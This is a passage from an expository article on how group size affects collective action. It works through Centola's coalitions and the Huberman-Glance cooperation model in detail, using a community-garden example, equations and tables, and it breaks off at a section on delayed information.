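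A large city is more likely to have a major riot even if its crowds are no bigger than those elsewhere, because more of them gather. If each crowd independently has a 10% chance of turning into a major riot, a city with ten crowds has a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

Large groups may also produce starters by accident. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups at Granovetter's critical level of variation, with an average personal threshold of 25% of the group. When people always followed their thresholds, average participation in groups of 1,000 was only 26%. They then made people occasionally act too early or fail to act when they normally would, with an average error rate of about 3%. With these errors, everyone took part within ten rounds in groups of 1,000 and within 25 rounds in groups of 100. In groups of ten, the result was still unpredictable after 100 rounds, because ten people make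 too few errors to bridge the gaps between thresholds.

### Coalitions that start together

If nobody gains by acting alone, a group needs some other way to find its starters. Centola (2013), in *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, objects that critical mass theory doesn't explain how groups do this. Even people with plenty of resources have to discover who else is interested and agree on what to do.

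In Centola's model, 1,000 people can each make one contribution, at a cost of 1, to a good. At first each contribution adds more than the one before, and later each adds less. People value the complete good at 600 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. The first contribution adds so little that only someone who valued the good at about 1,820 would make it, and nobody values it that highly. But people can form coalitions whose members contribute only if all of them do. The eighth contribution adds about 1.7 times as much as the first, so it is worth making for anyone who values the good at more than about 1,055. Ten people in the simulated population valued it that highly, enough to form a coalition of eight. A smaller coalition would have failed because too few people would have found its last contribution worthwhile.

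Once the eight have contributed, the next contribution is worth more, and more people contribute until the curve flattens. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium in this population, and the group leaves it only because eight people can change their choices together.

In Centola's model, a larger population generally needs a larger coalition, because each contribution has less effect unless the benefit is completely undivided. When the benefit is completely divided, the coalition must include half of any large population. The proportion drops to 19% when the benefit is one-tenth of the way towards being undivided, and to 7% at two-tenths. At the halfway point, a coalition of between 8 and 25 people can start collective action in a population of 20,000. Centola therefore shows that large groups can start, but not that they start more easily than small ones.

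Interested people must also be able to reach one another. In Centola's model, where people could recruit only among 24 contacts, coalitions of eight succeeded in more than 80% of runs if the contacts had similar interests and knew each other. Such coalitions almost never formed if the contacts were scattered at random across the population. Oliver and Marwell's wealthy donors who know each other are thus much better placed to act together than equally interested strangers.

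### Objections and the 2001 assessment

Critical mass theory also depends on whether people with unequal resources can give only part of what they have. In Oliver and Marwell's models, a rich person with a moderate interest in the good can do so. Other theorists require each contributor to give everything or nothing, and they often find that inequality reduces cooperation, because rich people with moderate interest then give nothing. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell accept that the all-or-nothing model is right for movements that ask recruits to give up all their possessions, but they think partial contributions are more common.

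Susanne Lohmann used evidence from the Leipzig demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 to challenge the importance of unusually committed people. She argued that protest accelerates when moderates join early. Her argument need not contradict Granovetter's model, in which a starter achieves little unless people with slightly higher personal thresholds follow.

Oliver and Marwell also examined how other researchers had used their work. They found 223 journal articles that cited it and counted about 66% of these as passing references, including 60 they did not read because they could not find them or because the abstracts suggested the theory was not central. Of the 163 they read, 87 mentioned the theory only in passing and 57 mentioned a specific claim without its context. Only 19 summarised the theory in detail or built on it, and 13 of those were formal models rather than empirical tests.

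Oliver and Marwell acknowledged that few data supported the details of their models. They stood by their claim that the effect of group size depends on the production function, and their observation that a fairly small group is often at the core of collective action. They were less confident about how that core draws in everyone else. All-or-none agreements had gained little empirical support, and theory and evidence both seemed to them to favor the view that some people act partly because they expect to influence what others do next.

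## Players who expect to be followed: the Huberman-Glance model with exact information

Someone who expects to influence others may contribute even when their contribution alone would leave them worse off. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, built a model of group size around this expectation in *The outbreak of cooperation* (1993). They extended it to several kinds of belief about influence in *Beliefs and Cooperation*.

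The model has two critical group sizes. Below n_min, according to Huberman and Glance, cooperation is the only outcome, and above n* it cannot last. Both sizes have simple formulas if players have exact information, meaning they see without error how many people contribute. Huberman and Glance call this perfect information, a term game theorists also use for seeing every earlier move in a turn-based game.

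### The payoff and the horizon

The good in this model is linear. Each contribution costs c and produces b, which the n members divide equally. Huberman and Glance assume that b > c > b/n, so general cooperation benefits everyone, but a single contribution returns less to the contributor than it costs.

Suppose the members of a community garden can each spend one morning a week on the shared beds. A morning's work costs the person who does it c = 1 and yields vegetables worth b = 2.5, which all the members share equally. In a garden with ten members, someone who works gets back 0.25 from their own morning, a loss of 0.75. If all ten work, each gains 1.5 a week. If the gardeners faced this choice only once, nobody would work in any garden with more than b/c = 2.5 members.

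In fact they face it repeatedly. Each gardener reconsiders at an average rate α, and they do so at different times. They can work out from the vegetables they receive how many people are working. They discount future payoffs, giving a payoff t weeks from now a weight of e^(−t/H). The horizon H is roughly how long a player expects the arrangement to last. A horizon of 50 weeks corresponds to a 98% chance each week that the arrangement will continue for another.

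### Beliefs about influence

Players believe that contributing encourages others to contribute and that refusing encourages others to refuse. Let D(t) be the difference a player expects their choice to make, after t weeks, to the fraction of the group that contributes. At first it is only the player's own contribution, so D(0) = 1/n. Huberman and Glance assume that it then grows towards 1:

D(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/n) · e^(−αEt/n)

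E measures how strongly the player expects to be imitated, and it depends on f, the fraction of the group now contributing. Because the exponent contains E/n, the difference grows more slowly in a larger group. If α and E are both 1, a player expects their choice to affect 67% of a group of ten after ten weeks, but only 13% of a group of 77. Huberman and Glance compare this to a student who wants to skip class, which nobody will notice in a lecture of 500 but the professor may well object to in a seminar of ten.

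They concentrate on two forms of E(f):

- **Bandwagon expectations**, E(f) = f. Players expect others to copy them more strongly the more people already cooperate. When few towns recycle, for example, news that one more has started makes little impression, but it carries more weight once many towns have joined.
- **Opportunistic expectations**, E(f) = 4f(1 − f). Expected influence is greatest when half the group cooperates, and falls to zero when everybody does. A listener who thinks a public radio station already has enough donations may expect nobody to react if one more person gives nothing.

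With flat expectations, E is the same however many people contribute. Huberman and Glance also describe two classes of belief in which a player expects to have a strong influence even when hardly anyone cooperates, but they set these aside as unrealistic.

### The rule for cooperating

At time t, a player who contributes expects to be better off by b·D(t) − c than if they had refused. Adding up these differences over the future, with the discount, gives

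∫₀^∞ e^(−t/H) · [b·D(t) − c] dt = H(b − c) − Hb(n − 1)/(n + HαE).

The player contributes if this is positive, which requires (b − c)(n + HαE) > b(n − 1). The terms in bn cancel, leaving the condition

E(f) > (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)).

The numerator is n times the immediate loss from contributing, c − b/n. In the denominator, b − c is each member's gain if everybody cooperates, and Hα is the average number of times a player reviews the choice within one horizon. A player therefore needs to expect more influence in a larger group, and less if cooperation is more valuable or the horizon is longer.

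For the garden, with H = 50, α = 1, b = 2.5 and c = 1, the required influence is (n − 2.5)/75. It is 0.1 in a group of 10 and 0.63 in a group of 50.

With bandwagon expectations, E is the fraction of people who contribute, so in a group of 50 each player contributes when more than 63% of the group does. *Diversity and Collective Action* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) calls this conditional cooperation and compares it to tit-for-tat, the two-player strategy of copying the other player's last move. The players also resemble Granovetter's crowd, except that they all have the same personal threshold, which comes from a calculation and rises with group size.

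An equilibrium in this model is a state in which no player who reviewed their choice would change it, given their beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, so a player may do worse in equilibrium than they would by choosing differently.

### The size above which cooperation cannot last

Bandwagon expectations are strongest when everyone contributes, where E = 1. Universal cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the required influence is below 1. Setting (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)) equal to 1 and solving for n gives

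n* = Hα(b/c − 1) + b/c.

In the garden, n* = 50 × 1.5 + 2.5 = 77.5, which Huberman and Glance round down to 77. Universal cooperation can last in a group of 77, but in a group of 78 even a player who sees everyone else working will stop.

If players expected no influence, the limit would be b/c, or 2.5. The rest of n* comes from the expected influence and grows in proportion to the horizon. With a horizon of 200 weeks, n* would be 302.5.

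With opportunistic expectations n* is the same, because E again has a maximum of 1. But this maximum occurs when half the group contributes, so the cooperation that survives near n* is much weaker. In a group of 77, opportunistic players are willing to contribute only while between 36 and 41 people do. When 42 contribute, the next contributor to reconsider stops, and when 41 contribute, the next non-contributor to reconsider starts. Identical players therefore take turns free riding. Opportunistic expectations can't keep everyone contributing in any group larger than b/c, because nobody expects to have any influence when everybody else cooperates.

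### The size below which one cooperator is enough

Huberman and Glance state a formula for n_min without deriving it, but it follows from asking when a single contributor is enough to bring in the rest. With one contributor, f = 1/n. Bandwagon players who see this will contribute if

1/n > (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)).

Multiplying out and treating the two sides as equal gives cn² − bn − Hα(b − c) = 0. The positive solution is the published formula,

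n_min = [b + √(b² + 4Hαc(b − c))]/(2c).

For the garden, this is (2.5 + √306.25)/2 = 10. In a group of nine, the required influence is 0.087 and one contributor makes up 0.111 of the group, so the first contributor has reason to continue and everyone else joins when they next review their choice. In a group of ten, both numbers are 0.1 and the players are indifferent. In a group of eleven, a lone contributor is too small a fraction of the group, and stops at the next review unless others have joined by then.

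For opportunistic players, E(1/n) is 4(1/n)(1 − 1/n), which is close to 4/n in all but the smallest groups. Using 4/n replaces the 4 under the square root with 16, and n_min becomes 18.6, compared with about 18.1 without the approximation. In either case, the largest group in which one cooperator is enough has 18 players.

The table gives the smallest number of contributors that will bring in more people or keep everyone contributing. Once a bandwagon group reaches that number, it ends with everyone contributing, while an opportunistic group that reaches it alternates between the two numbers in the last column.

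| Group size | Influence required | Bandwagon: contributors needed | Opportunistic: contributors needed | Opportunistic: eventual contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 8 or 9 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 4 | 1 | 17 or 18 |
| 19 | 0.22 | 5 | 2 | 17 or 18 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 32 | 10 | 40 or 41 |
| 77 | 0.99 | 77 | 36 | 41 or 42 |
| 78 | 1.01 | none is enough | none is enough | 0 |

### Why there is a gap between the two sizes

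When group size is between n_min and n*, cooperation lasts if many people contribute at the start, but a lone contributor stops. The range is wide because n* depends on the greatest influence a player ever expects, while n_min depends on the influence a player expects when only one person contributes. With bandwagon expectations, these influences are 1 and 1/n, respectively.

When one person contributes, the influence players expect depends on how steeply E rises from zero. If the slope there is s, E is about s/n, and n_min solves cn² − bn − sHα(b − c) = 0. The slope is 1 for bandwagon expectations and 4 for opportunistic ones, which is why their values of n_min differ. When the horizon is long, n_min grows roughly in proportion to √(sH). Increasing the horizon from 50 to 200 weeks therefore raises n_min for bandwagon players only from 10 to 18.6, while n* nearly quadruples. The range of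 group sizes in which both outcomes survive therefore widens.

Opportunists seem easier to start than bandwagon players only because of the factor of 4 in E(f) = 4f(1 − f), which produces the slope of 4 and makes the two kinds of belief equally strong at their peaks. If E were f(1 − f), the two would be almost equally strong when few people contribute. One cooperator would then be enough in opportunistic groups of up to nine, as in bandwagon groups, and n* would fall to about 21. Huberman and Glance say the shapes of their functions are only representative, and in the 1993 paper they call their choice "somewhat arbitrary".

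Flat expectations leave no gap. If E always equals some number e, the number of people contributing has no effect on a player's choice. Everybody contributes when

n < eHα(b/c − 1) + b/c,

and nobody does in larger groups. With e = 1 the critical size is 77.5, with e = 0.5 it is 40, and with e = 0 it is the 2.5 of the game played once. No group size allows both outcomes, just as in an ordinary linear game.

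### The need for a first cooperator

Huberman and Glance describe cooperation below n_min as "the only possible global outcome". With exact information, this is true only if somebody is already contributing. In a garden of nine where nobody works, f is zero, so bandwagon players expect to have no influence. Contributing requires an expected influence of 0.087, so nobody starts. The same happens in every group larger than b/c. It also happens with opportunistic expectations, because 4f(1 − f) is zero when f is zero.

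Non-cooperation is therefore still an equilibrium in gardens of every size from three upwards. The model fails the lone-contributor test because its players, who otherwise expect to be followed, do not expect anyone to follow them when nobody is contributing yet. How easily a group can leave the non-cooperative equilibrium changes at n_min. A garden of nine needs one committed participant to leave it, a garden of eighteen with bandwagon expectations needs four, and a garden of 77 needs everybody.

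Huberman and Glance explain that a group with exact information stays in whichever equilibrium its starting point leads to. If players sometimes misjudge how many others contribute, a mistake can lead one of them to cooperate first.

In the published rule, players judge their influence by the level of cooperation they have already observed. If they also counted the contribution they were about to make, a player deciding whether to contribute first would use f = 1/n instead of f = 0 and, in groups smaller than n_min, would contribute without having seen anyone else do so. Universal refusal would then no longer be an equilibrium in those groups.

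Flat expectations remove non-cooperation as an equilibrium, because a player expects the same influence when nobody contributes as when everybody does. The beliefs that Huberman and Glance set aside as unrealistic would also remove it if they were strong enough. For example, if E were 1 − f, the first contributor would expect the greatest influence, and in the garden non-cooperation would not be an equilibrium in any group of 77 or fewer. Whether non-cooperation remains an equilibrium in small groups thus depends on how much influence players expect when nobody has contributed, which is zero in both of the functions that Huberman and Glance study in detail.

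### The same calculation with an undivided benefit

In their 1993 paper, Huberman and Glance model only goods that members divide. Repeating their calculation for an undivided good shows how much the upper limit depends on this assumption.

Suppose each contribution gives b to every member, whatever the size of the group. For contributing not to pay for itself, c must now be greater than b, and for general cooperation to be worthwhile, nb must be greater than c. If the fraction contributing rises by D(t), each member gains nb·D(t) where before they gained b·D(t). The same steps then give a new rule:

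E(f) > n(c − b)/(Hα(nb − c)).

With a divided benefit, the required influence grows without bound as the group grows, but here it falls towards (c − b)/(Hαb). If this limit is below 1, bandwagon players can sustain universal cooperation in arbitrarily large groups, and there is no n*. If it is 1 or more, they cannot sustain it at any group size.

Suppose the gardeners build a wall that shelters all their plots equally, and a morning's work costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each member. With Hα = 50, the required influence is 0.06 in a group of three, 0.025 in a group of ten and just over 0.02 in a group of a thousand. Universal cooperation is an equilibrium in every group of three or more.

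Cooperation can even fail in a small group and survive in a larger one. If a morning's work is worth only 0.03 to each member, the required influence falls below 1 only when the group has at least 95 members. A group of 100 can therefore sustain general cooperation, but a group of 50 can't, even though its members would each receive 1.5 at a cost of 1 if all of them cooperated.

Large groups still need some members to contribute first. When the work is worth 0.5 to each member, one contributor is enough to get bandwagon players to join in groups of three to 47, but not in larger ones. In a group of a thousand, 21 people must contribute before the others join. Removing the upper limit makes cooperation possible in groups of any size, but does not make it the only equilibrium.

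The upper limit disappears partly because Huberman and Glance assume that a player in a larger group expects to influence a smaller fraction of its members but no fewer people. In the formula for D(t), the fraction affected initially grows at a rate of about αE/n, or about αE people per week in a group of any size. Each follower is worth b to the player regardless of group size, unless members divide the benefit, in which case each follower is worth less in a larger group.

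The 1993 paper's verbal description of the assumption differs from its equation. In the description, a player expects to bring in roughly f/n additional *members* each period, so the expected number of followers also falls as the group grows. If the equation matched this description, the upper limit on group size would return even for an undivided benefit. For the wall worth 0.5 to each member, universal cooperation could last only in groups of 47 or fewer. For the original garden, n* would drop from 77.5 to 10. The conclusion that cooperation can last among dozens of people therefore depends on the equation, which assumes much more influence than the description does.

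### Whether the beliefs have to be correct

The main objection to the model is that it assumes beliefs about influence without requiring them to be true. In a garden of 50 where everyone works, the others will continue as long as at least 32 people work, so one person could stop without anyone following. That person would save 1 a week and lose only 0.05 in vegetables. But a bandwagon player expects that stopping would lead roughly one more person to stop in each of the first few weeks. Universal cooperation is an equilibrium in this group only because everybody is mistaken about how the others would react.

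In small groups players make the opposite mistake. A lone contributor in a garden of nine expects to attract about one follower in ten weeks, but each of the other eight will join when they next reconsider, on average about a week later. A player who knew this would start contributing even if nobody else was, and could later stop without losing the others. One such player among eight ordinary ones would therefore be enough to end non-cooperation.

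If all the players had correct beliefs, the result would depend on why they react to one another. In a linear game, self-interested players who consider only the immediate payoff do not react to one another, so the correct value of E is zero and the critical size returns to b/c, or 2.5.

For many goods, correct beliefs would discourage contributions even more. Sugden (1985), in *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, argued that if people judge one another's reactions correctly, each will expect the others to respond to a larger contribution by giving less. He concluded that, under most reasonable assumptions, nobody then contributes anything. He was also criticizing other economists, some of whom had hoped that allowing for expected reactions would bring the theory closer to how generous people actually are.

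*Evolution of Consistent Conjectures in Semi-Aggregative Representation of Games* (Possajennikov, 2016) gives a reason to expect players' beliefs about how others will respond to become correct. In its model, more successful beliefs spread through a population. Possajennikov proves that, in games with smooth payoffs, a belief can be evolutionarily stable only if it is approximately correct at equilibrium. In one example, three people divide their money between private spending and a public good, and each benefits half as much from the others' contributions as from their own. The stable belief is that giving one more unit raises the amount of the good one enjoys by only 0.78 units, because the others will cut back. If they benefited equally from all contributions, the correct belief would be that the others cut back by the full amount, as in the case Sugden described.

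These results do not apply directly to Huberman and Glance's model. Possajennikov's players choose how much to give, and they value each additional unit of the good less than the last. Huberman and Glance's players either contribute or do not, and each contribution adds the same amount.

Repeated play can also make a belief in imitation correct. If everyone will stop contributing once one person stops, a player is right to expect refusal to spread, and may contribute to prevent it. But such a rule can sustain cooperation without giving players any reason to start it, so universal refusal is still an equilibrium. Bandwagon expectations likewise support cooperation among people who already cooperate.

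Huberman and Glance defend their assumption by citing voting experiments in which people treated their own choices as a sign of what others would choose, even without any causal connection. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which kind of voter decides an election. Under one theory, students could imagine that by voting they would induce like-minded people to vote. More students said they would vote under this theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

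The experiment suggests that people's unjustified belief in their own influence can affect what they intend to do, but it is less clear that it supports bandwagon expectations. Students who take their own vote as a sign of how similar people will vote do not need to see others vote first, and they have no obvious reason to expect less influence when few people have voted. Their reasoning is closer to flat expectations, which would remove non-cooperation as an equilibrium in groups below the critical size. The study also measured what students said they would do in a single election, so it cannot show whether the belief would survive repeated experience of not being followed.

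There is better evidence that people expect to matter less in larger groups. In *Illusions of efficacy*, Kerr (1989) found in two experiments that people felt their contribution was more effective in smaller groups, even though group size did not affect their actual chance of helping the group get the good. In another experiment, where a third of the group had to contribute, people generally thought small groups were more likely to succeed, even under some conditions where large groups were. Kerr attributes these errors to people generalising too far from their experience of groups of different sizes. His experiments support Huberman and Glance's assumption that influence seems smaller in larger groups, but they concern a player's effect on the group's success, not how many people will follow that player.

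Players have better reason to expect others to follow them when the good is accelerating. Oliver and Marwell thought that people contributing to such a good could reasonably expect to motivate others. In Huberman and Glance's linear game, one player's contribution does not increase what another would gain by contributing, so others would follow only because of their own beliefs or habits.

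## The same model when contributions are seen with error

If nobody is cooperating, bandwagon players with exact information never start, but players who misjudge how many others are cooperating can. A gardener who wrongly believes that two neighbours are working may begin to work, and the others can then see someone who really is working. In *Diversity and Collective Action*, Huberman and Glance add such mistakes to their model and find that the mistakes can start cooperation in small groups and end it in large ones.

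### The average player

In this version, each player's choice is seen correctly with probability p, which is not the probability of contributing used in earlier sections. With probability 1 − p, a contribution looks like a refusal or a refusal looks like a contribution. A gardener who contributes may plant seedlings that die, and one who doesn't may pull up a few weeds while passing through. The errors are independent of one another. At p = 1 every choice is seen correctly, and at p = 0.5 the number of apparent contributors is unrelated to the number who chose to contribute.

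If a fraction f of the group contributes, the fraction that appears to contribute has an average of

m = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose p is 0.9 and nobody works in a garden of 20. A gardener who looks around sees two workers on average, and sees five or more about 4% of the time. If all 20 work, the average is 18. Errors therefore make an idle garden look busier than it is and a busy one look idler.

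As before, a bandwagon player contributes if the apparent fraction exceeds the required influence. With the garden's payoffs and a horizon of 50 weeks, this is f_crit = (n − 2.5)/75. Huberman and Glance approximate the apparent fraction by a normal distribution, so a player who reviews their choice contributes with probability

ρ(f) = Φ((m − f_crit)/σ), where σ = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since players review their choices at an average rate α, the fraction contributing changes at the rate

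df/dt = α[ρ(f) − f].

This mean-field equation follows the average and ignores random deviations from it. At a fixed point, ρ(f) equals f, so as many people start contributing as stop. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Fixed points are a looser idea than the equilibria in the earlier sections, because some players at a fixed point are acting on a mistaken count.

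### Four ranges of group size

When cooperation and non-cooperation are both stable, a long enough run of errors will eventually push the group from one to the other. Huberman and Glance ask which state the group would spend more time in over the long run. With the garden's numbers and p = 1, they find four ranges.

| Group size | Stable outcomes | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | mostly cooperation | mostly cooperation |
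| 11 to 40 | both | mostly cooperation |
| 41 to 76 | both | mostly non-cooperation |
| 77 or more | mostly non-cooperation | mostly non-cooperation |

The first and last boundaries are n_min and n*. (Strictly, n* is 77.5, so 77 belongs in the row above.) The boundary at 40 is new, and it comes from a function that works like the height of a landscape:

Ω(f) = ∫₀ᶠ [x − ρ(x)] dx.

The group tends to move toward lower values of Ω, and the stable fixed points are the local minima of Ω. Over a very long period, the probability of finding the group at f is proportional to e^(−nΩ(f)), so a large group spends nearly all its time near the lowest minimum.

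When errors are very rare, ρ jumps from 0 to 1 at f_crit. The climb out of non-cooperation then has height f_crit²/2, and the climb out of cooperation has height (1 − f_crit)²/2. The two heights are equal when f_crit is 0.5, which in the garden means a group of 40. In smaller groups, non-cooperation is easier to leave than cooperation, and in larger groups the reverse is true. This boundary stays at 40 for every p because errors in the two directions are equally likely.

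Huberman and Glance call the long-run outcome "optimal", which can mislead. In a garden with 60 members, hardly anybody works in the "optimal" state, although every member would gain 1.5 a week if everybody did.

### How error moves the boundaries

Solving ρ(f) = f for the garden at several levels of error gives the following ranges.

| p | Only cooperation is stable | Both are stable | Only non-cooperation is stable |
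|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | up to 5 | 6 to 76 | 77 or more |
| 0.99 | up to 9 | 10 to 74 | 75 or more |
| 0.9 | up to 20 | 21 to 62 | 63 or more |
| 0.8 | up to 28 | 29 to 53 | 54 or more |
| 0.7 | up to 35 | 36 to 45 | 46 or more |

More error narrows the middle range from both ends. In small groups, some players start contributing because they mistake refusers for contributors. If p is 0.9 and nobody works in a garden of nine, 61% of the gardeners who look around will see at least one apparent worker, which is enough to make them start. In large groups, cooperation can break down because players fail to recognize some of the contributors. A player in a garden of 70 needs to see more than 90% of the group at work to keep working. If everyone works and p is 0.9, players see 90% of the group working on average, so about half of those who review their choice will stop.

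The middle range disappears when p falls to 0.59 according to Huberman and Glance, or to about 0.597 by the calculation used for the table. With still more error, every group size has only one fixed point, and cooperation declines smoothly as the group grows. At p = 0.55, about 90% of people contribute in a garden of 35, 63% in a garden of 39, 36% in a garden of 41 and 7% in a garden of 45.

Error doesn't change the lone-contributor test, because a gardener who knew that nobody was working would still refuse. Cooperation starts only because players take the apparent number of contributors at face value. If they knew that p was 0.9, they could correct for the average error by subtracting 0.1 from the apparent fraction and dividing by 0.8. Their estimates would then be right on average but still vary. With this correction, cooperation is the only stable outcome in gardens of up to 17, rather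 than 20, and can survive in gardens of up to 69, rather than 62. In small groups, most of the effect therefore comes from variation in what players see rather than from bias. But a player who was certain beforehand that nobody would contribute would attribute every apparent contribution to error and never start.

The text of *Diversity and Collective Action* reverses the direction of these effects. It has n* falling and n_min rising as p increases, and a single outcome at every group size when p is *above* 0.59. The paper's own diagram shows the ranges merging as error increases, which agrees with the table. The text would be correct if p measured error instead of accuracy.

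The mean-field equation also fails to reproduce n_min. As p approaches 1, the lower boundary in the table falls towards b/c, or 2.5, rather than 10. The value of 10 depends on one gardener being the smallest possible number of contributors, but the equation treats f as continuous. In a garden of nine, the equation therefore makes non-cooperation stable against disturbances smaller than one gardener could cause. The table also shows a boundary of nine at p = 0.99, but this is a coincidence.

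### Waiting for a large enough mistake

A group in the less stable of two stable outcomes is in what physicists call a metastable state. Small errors die out, because a player who has misjudged the others usually sees more accurately at the next review. The group leaves only when many players happen to err in the same direction at about the same time. Huberman and Glance estimate the average wait as

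t = constant × e^(nh/σ),

where h is the height of the climb and σ measures the error. If h and σ stayed the same, the wait would grow exponentially with group size. In fact both change with n, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Once enough players have changed their behaviour, the others follow quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of n. An observer would therefore see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden shift to cooperation or refusal, with no change in the payoffs to explain it.

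Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, find a similar division in a game where people choose between an existing practice and a better one that benefits them only if others adopt it too. The expected time until most people adopt the new practice grows exponentially with the population when noise is below a critical level, but stays under a fixed limit for any population size when noise is above it. If about 5% of people adopt the new practice by mistake when nobody else has, most of the population typically adopts it after each person has reviewed their choice 20 to 50 times. Large groups can switch quickly in this game because the fraction of people who must adopt the practice to make it worthwhile doesn't depend on population size, whereas in the garden that fraction rises with every new member.

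### What the average hides in a group of 20

Kreindler and Young prove that their mean-field results hold for large finite populations. Huberman and Glance apply their mean-field approximation to groups of 6 to 12, although they acknowledge that it is exact only for infinitely large groups. Tracking the number of contributors as it changes by one person at a time gives exact results for small groups. The next table gives these results for gardens where nobody works at first and p is 0.9. The calculation assumes that players review their choices once a week on average, with new errors each time and no delay in what they see.

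| Group size | Apparent contributors needed | Average wait until half the group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 21 | 6 | 20 weeks |
| 22 | 6 | 12 weeks |
| 25 | 8 | about 6,000 weeks |

In the mean-field equation, non-cooperation becomes stable at a size of 21. In the exact calculation, the wait to escape it does start to rise steeply at about that size, but a garden of 21 still escapes within months. The wait also doesn't rise with every added member. Gardens of 21 and 22 both need six apparent contributors, and the larger one escapes sooner because it has one more person who might appear to be contributing. Huberman and Glance found that the height of the climb rose fairly regularly with group size, except for some outliers. Such outliers could arise because the required number of contributors rises only in whole numbers.

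The normal approximation is much worse when errors are rare. If nobody works in a garden of nine and p is 0.99, a gardener has an 8.6% chance of seeing at least one apparent worker, which is enough to make them start. Under the normal approximation, that chance is only 1%. If each gardener reviews their choice once a week, the 8.6% chance means that the first will start after about nine days on average.

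For groups of 6 to 20, mean-field reasoning can therefore show which outcome errors favour and roughly where the waiting time becomes very long, but not how long the wait is or where a boundary lies to within one or two members.

The number of people each player observes can matter more than the size of the whole group. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies a large population whose members each look at only a few others and sometimes choose the worse option. In a game like Kreindler and Young's, there is a single equilibrium at every level of noise exactly when one adopter in the sample is enough to make adopting at least as good as not adopting. This condition resembles the one for n_min, with the sample in place of the group, so a large population can behave like a small group when its members see little of it. For example, if people in a large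 city will contribute when they see at least 23% of others doing so, one contributor is enough in a sample of four (25%) but not in a sample of five (20%). When nobody contributes, no sample contains a contributor, so the first contributors in Osawa's model are people who choose the worse option.

### Two groups of six become a group of twelve

Huberman and Glance also simulated groups whose members reviewed their choices at random times. In one simulation, two cooperating groups of six merge. The players have the same costs and benefits as the gardeners but a horizon of only 9.5 periods, and p is 0.93. In a group of six, a player contributes after seeing two contributors. In the merged group, the required fraction is two-thirds, or eight of the twelve, and the group does not cooperate in the long run.

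Cooperation still lasted a long time, because everybody was contributing at the merger and a player in such a group sees fewer than eight contributors in only about one review in a thousand. In the run the paper illustrates, cooperation lasted almost 4,000 periods and then collapsed. The average was about 5,000, with a range from less than 1,000 to more than 10,000. Lowering p from 0.93 to 0.91, which reduced the height of the climb by 21%, typically shortened cooperation from thousands of periods to hundreds. Recovery would take many orders of magnitude longer than the collapse had taken to arrive.

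The averages depend heavily on how indifferent players choose. Because the requirement is exactly eight out of twelve, a player who sees eight contributors is indifferent, and in the model such players choose at random. An exact calculation under this rule, without the one-period delay included in the simulations, gives an average of about 600 periods. The average would be about 100 if indifferent players always refused and about 95,000 if they always contributed. The simulations are good evidence that cooperation can long outlast the small groups in which it began, but the figure of 5,000 does not generalize beyond them.

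### Players with different beliefs

So far, all players have required the same apparent level of cooperation. Huberman and Glance next let each player's requirement differ from f_crit by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ′. To a good approximation, this replaces σ in the formula for ρ with √(σ² + σ′²). Diversity therefore has the same effect as additional error, except that it doesn't make cooperation look more common than it is when few players cooperate, or less common when most do.

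In the merged group of twelve, σ′ equals σ, about 7 percentage points. Cooperation then lasted about 1,300 periods on average, roughly a quarter as long as among identical players. The least patient members stopped contributing after smaller misjudgements, and each one who stopped brought the others closer to stopping too. Kreindler and Young likewise find that lasting differences in payoffs can speed up a switch, as random mistakes do.

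Larger differences can produce cooperation in stages. In another simulation, a group of twelve contains three subgroups, which require apparent cooperation of 13%, 47% and 80%. If each has four members, the first subgroup starts contributing after seeing two apparent contributors, the second after seeing six, and the third after seeing ten. Errors therefore have to add only two apparent contributors to the real ones at each stage. With p = 0.98, the subgroups joined one after another until everybody contributed. A uniform group with the same average requirement would have been almost equally likely to end up in either outcome. The subgroups join in sequence, as people do in Granovetter's crowd, but here errors can make up for gaps between the thresholds.

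Huberman and Glance also merged two groups of six people. Those in the first group required 37% cooperation and were already cooperating. Those in the second required more (67% according to the text, 63% according to a caption) and were not cooperating. Half of the merged group was then contributing, which satisfied the first six but not the others. This lasted for a while, until errors tipped the whole group into general cooperation or general refusal, with equal probability.

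The example shows that a half-cooperating state can persist, but it gives little reason to think that mixing willing and unwilling people makes cooperation more likely. The authors conclude that diversity improved the group's chances, because a uniform group with the same average requirement would usually have ended in refusal. But their uniform group requires 57%, while the two subgroups average 50% or 52%, depending on which figure is correct. A uniform group at that level would also have been close to evenly balanced.

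Joining two groups had a better result in the model in Bruggeman and Sprik's *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty*. Its players conform to the people around them, with a bias towards cooperation, and do not calculate payoffs or expect to influence anyone. The turmoil of a riot or a disaster makes some of them cooperate by accident, and at a critical level of turmoil these accidents set off a cascade of cooperation. In simulations of two separate groups of ten, only the group with the stronger interest in the good began to cooperate. When the groups were linked by a few random ties, that group drew in the other.

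The critical level of turmoil was much lower in small groups, even though the model does not divide the benefit among members or have them believe that their influence shrinks as the group grows. The related paper *Spontaneous cooperation for public goods* (2018) also reports that this kind of cooperation is most likely in small groups. Small groups can thus have an advantage just because fewer accidents have to coincide. In Huberman and Glance's model, they have this advantage as well as a lower requirement.

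### When opportunists see old information

In many groups, people learn what others have done only after a delay. The delay has little effect on bandwagon players, who cooperate more when they see others cooperating more, and its length does not affect the stability of their fixed points. Opportunistic players, who stop contributing when they see that nearly everybody else contributes, are more sensitive to the delay.

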